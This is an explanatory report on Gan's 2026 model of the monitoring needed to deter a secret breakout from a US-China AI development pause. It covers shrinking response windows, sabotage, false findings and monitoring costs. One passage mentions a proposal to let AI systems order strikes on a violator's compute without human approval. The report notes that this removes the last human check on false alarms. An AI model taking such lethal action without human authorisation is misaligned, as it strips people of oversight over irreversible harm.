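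## How much monitoring is needed when time to respond is short

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that a monitoring system can deter a secret AI project that would take only one year, even if the system would take two and a half years, on average, to notice it. The paper, by an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. It calculates the least monitoring that deters cheating and the most that the countries would pay for. Gan had in mind agreements like Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a pause by the United States and China.

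### The choice each country faces

One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both have agreed to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue research on safety. Either can secretly break the agreement. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the two race. Each country's payoff depends on what both do.

| Outcome | Payoff |
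|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond (T) | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs by assuming that each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4. If both pause or both race, each gets half of that control, worth 2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all this value is 10 percent if neither country develops AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

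Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). So both race, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

### The least monitoring that deters

Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within a response window of w months is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A country that breaks out gets T if nobody finds out in time and R if somebody does. It has no reason to break out if

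e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Solving for m gives a floor on monitoring:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the chance of detecting a breakout in time is 32 percent, and the average wait for a finding is 31 months.

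About 68 percent of attempted breakouts would therefore succeed, but the threat still deters countries from trying. A country gains only 0.7 over cooperation if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a roughly one-in-three chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the expected gain. As in the first inspection games, the chance of detection must reach d/(b + d), which is 32 percent when d = 0.7 and b = 1.5, but the new model also requires detection to come before a deadline.

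This might not reassure a country in such a pause, because a rival that misjudged the odds, or valued a breakout more than assumed in the model, could attempt one and would probably succeed. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings per month, six times the floor.

### The most that both countries will pay

Monitoring costs each country 27m in the example. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. If η stands for the cost per unit of monitoring, the ceiling is

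m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings per month.

An agreement is possible when the floor is below the ceiling for both countries, as it is at the start of the pause. Monitoring at the floor then reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. The two countries could agree on enough monitoring to deter each other, but even at the ceiling they would have only a 49 percent chance of detecting a breakout in time.

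Passing this test doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If each country expects the other to advance, each still does best by advancing.

### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a follower that breaks out later has more compute, so it needs less time to catch up with the paused leader. The leader's response window is that catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

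| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At 18.9 months into the pause, the window to respond is 6.89 months long, and the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout equals the maximum each country would accept rather than race. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country worse off than a race, so neither would accept it. A comparison of only the two countries' AI systems would show no change over those two years.

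A fixed deadline for detecting violations therefore becomes too slow over time. An agreement might require inspectors to find any secret advance within a year, which suits a 12-month window. But a breakout that starts at month 12 succeeds in 8.61 months, so inspectors could find it after ten months and meet the deadline even though the follower had already overtaken the leader. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling the restart earlier.

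The table shows the last month in which the agreement can hold. That month depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country needs to restart after a finding.

| Time needed to restart | Half the cost | Original cost | Double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 18.9 | Never possible |
| 1 month | 30.6 | 14.8 | Never possible |
| 2 months | 25.4 | 10.9 | Never possible |

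The first figure, 31.8, marks the end of the model's range. The pause is due to last 36 months, and a breakout begun after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the leader restarts anyway.

Shared safety work also helps. If the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and so worth more to both. In the example, this moves the end date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

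### Where the 12 months come from

Gan takes the starting window from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower four to eight months behind would need roughly a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. The follower needs longer than its six-month lag because it makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. The model matches the two figures only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from this diffusion. The follower's own research is so slow that the leader could match it with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

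That makes secrecy about methods valuable. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. With no diffusion, the paper's formula for a follower that relies on its own research gives about 20 months.

The 12 months does not conflict with Plan A's estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a project with 1.5 percent of existing chips would need over a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The follower in the model has much less to do, because it only has to cover six months of progress that somebody else has already made.

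Covering those six months may not matter so much. In the model's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and goes unanswered for all 36 months overtakes the paused leader. Once the leader restarts, though, it is still the first to reach the final milestone, which is AI better than top human experts in every field. The payoffs therefore make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it militarily before its rival caught up. If only the final milestone mattered, this follower would gain little by breaking out, and the agreement would need much less monitoring.

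### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with more compute of its own depends less on copying, so its progress doesn't slow as it catches up. In the first four rows below, the follower still lags by six months, but how it makes progress varies. In the last four, the countries have equal capability and compute.

| The rival | Window at the start (months) | Last month an agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
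| Gets 81% of its progress from diffusion (the original case) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Gets none, but keeps pace with the leader | 6.0 | Never possible |
| Gets none, and has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never possible |
| Equal; a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never possible |
| Equal; a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
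| Equal; an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the original follower. If monitoring cost half as much, the window needed would fall to 3.45 months, so an agreement with this follower could at least begin.

When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. If any lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter a violation. An agreement is possible only if the violator needs a substantial lead before its rival loses the ability to respond, and nobody knows how large that lead would have to be.

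The leader might cheat too, but the original case assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. It would also end sooner if the leader expected to win more than half of the control in a race, because the follower would then have less to gain by cooperating. With 55 percent going to the leader, it would end at month 10.8.

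These results are awkward for Plan A, which would narrow the gap in AI capability between the two countries. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that China would nearly catch up in compute and that companies would have to publish their algorithms. The follower might therefore start the pause in the first row of the table and then move down the rows.

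### When the response is sabotage

In the model, a country that discovers a breakout restarts its own program, which always restores an even race. Sabotage is less dependable. The rest of this passage adapts the model to sabotage, using this report's own calculations.

Suppose the discovering country attacks instead of restarting. The violator gets the race payoff of 1.0 if the attack works and keeps the full breakout payoff of 3.2 if it fails. As in the earlier section on uncertain evidence, the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance that the attack works must reach a fixed level to deter a violation, here 32 percent. If sabotage works half the time, the chance of timely detection must reach about 64 percent. With a 12-month window, that requires 0.084 findings per month, well above the ceiling of 0.056.

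| Chance that sabotage works | Timely detection needed | Findings needed per month at the start | Findings needed per month at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 75% | 42% | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.132 | 0.184 |
| 30% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

At the original monitoring cost, sabotage has to work at least 65 percent of the time for an agreement to be possible. Halving the cost raises the ceiling to 0.111, and sabotage that works half the time could then support an agreement until about month 10. The same figures apply if the attack always works but leaders would order it after only half of the findings.

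A more destructive attack would reduce the monitoring needed for deterrence. If a successful attack left the violator with 0 instead of 1.0, and attacks worked half the time, deterrence would require 0.048 findings per month, just under the ceiling. This assumes that the extra damage doesn't make leaders more reluctant to attack.

These payoffs already give the country that kept the agreement a reason not to attack. After a finding, waiting is worth 0.6 to it and restarting is worth 1.0. An attack that works half the time, and otherwise leaves it as badly off as waiting, is worth 0.8 minus the cost of the attack. So a country that could restart would do that instead, and one that couldn't would attack only if the attack cost it less than 0.2. A country could also do both, and if a restart still restored the race after a failed attack, timely detection would again need to reach only 32 percent.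 The higher figures apply to a country that relies on sabotage alone, perhaps because it is too far behind for a restart to help.

The definition of a successful strike also matters, because destroying hardware may not delay a project for long. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, models missile and other physical strikes on computing hardware and estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. That would be long enough to undo a six-month catch-up, but the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, including chip factories. Destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing compute does little by itself, because new chips soon replace the old. The victim can also give its surviving chips to its best laboratory, which in the model nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and chip production.

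Sabotage would probably also become less effective over a long pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, better hardware and ways of training across scattered sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary. They conclude that deterrence can slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. If so, a long pause would both shorten the response window and reduce the chance of a successful attack, so the monitoring requirement would rise faster than in the original model.

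### If the window is a few days

Forethought describes a case with much less time to respond. Plan A stops most software progress around 2030, but the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal might take a couple of weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040.

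With Gan's payoffs, a two-week window requires about 0.83 findings per month, 15 times the ceiling, and a one-day window requires about 12, more than 200 times the ceiling. Restarting a program would hardly help in so little time, so Plan A relies on destroying the violator's compute. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the other side's forces. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them messages to continue.

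These arrangements should make an attack far more likely to work. But a violator might disable the shutdown mechanism first, or copy its model weights and new methods elsewhere before the missiles arrived. Forethought's main worry is whether leaders would go through with the attack. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers could expect to lose its own in return, and the violator would still have its head start. One proposed fix is to let AI systems order the bombing without human approval. That would save days of deliberation but remove the last chance for a person to catch a false alarm.

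Forethought leans toward pausing compute growth and letting software improve slowly instead. In Gan's model, the window would then stay at 12 months for as long as compute stayed constant. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by a member of the AI Futures Project, agrees that this version would be easier to enforce and worth working out. The main drawback for monitoring is that new software, unlike new chips, can leak to hidden projects, and faster leaks would shorten the window again.

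The example's doubling every six months is a fourfold increase per year, close to what Plan A projects for 2030 to 2033. For 2034 to 2040, which includes its planned pause at the level of top human experts, Plan A projects that compute will grow only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year. The window would then shrink much more slowly than in the example, though it might start out very short because of the compute already in place.

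### False findings

In the model, every finding is true and both countries accept it. Gan acknowledges that false findings would need a more complicated model and could make an agreement harder to reach.

As a rough calculation, suppose a false finding breaks up the agreement 10 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is cheating, and the two countries then race. The floor doesn't change, because a false finding can interrupt a real breakout as well as a pause that both countries are honoring. But each country now gains only 1.35 on average from cooperating, instead of 1.5, so the ceiling falls to 0.05 and the agreement can last until about month 16 instead of month 18.9. If false findings broke up the agreement more than 43 percent of the time, neither country would sign.

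The natural remedy for false findings is a second check before anyone responds. Barnett and Scher ask which slower but more reliable steps states could take after a first alarm, such as sending in inspectors or reviewing a data center's logs. If such a check took a month, the agreement would end at month 14.8, the same as with a month's delay in restarting. So even a check that caught every false finding would lengthen the agreement only if false findings would otherwise have ended it more than about 13 percent of the time. A check looks more worthwhile before sabotage, because a wrongful attack does far more harm than an unnecessary restart.

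### Payoffs and costs that nobody has measured

No evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, as Gan says, and the results are sensitive to them. If sole control were worth 8 instead of 4, with everything else the same, timely detection would have to reach 50 percent and the agreement would end around month 11.

The assumed risks matter even more. The example gives a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80 percent in the takeoff scenario behind the model's physical side. At 80 percent, a country that discovered a breakout would rather let its rival go ahead than start a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart would not be believable, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. Lower risks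 don't necessarily help. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from cooperation that the agreement fails almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

The monitoring cost is probably the least realistic number, at least for declared data centers. At the start of the pause, monitoring at the floor uses up more than half of what each country gains by cooperating. But in their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. A few billion dollars is very little to pay for cutting the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 percent. The detection rates also look low. If the chips' records were reliable, Shavit's sampling plan would have a 90 percent chance each month of catching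 a very large training run. That is equivalent to 2.3 findings per month, about 40 times the ceiling.

Undeclared data centers fit the model's low rates better. A search with a 2 percent chance of success each month would find too few secret projects within a year to deter a breakout. At 5 percent a month, it would deter a breakout until about month 16 if a restart always worked. If sabotage worked half the time, the search would need a success rate of about 8 percent a month from the start.

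The cost of 27 covers only money and other resources. Inspections also help a rival plan an attack, and the figure leaves out this security cost, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It can be added to the cost per unit of monitoring in Gan's formulas. The agreement becomes impossible from the start once the total exceeds 47, so a security cost about three quarters as large as the assumed resource cost would prevent it. Cheaper instruments would leave more room below 47 for the security cost but wouldn't reduce it. The security cost would probably be larger under a threat of sabotage than under a threat to restart.
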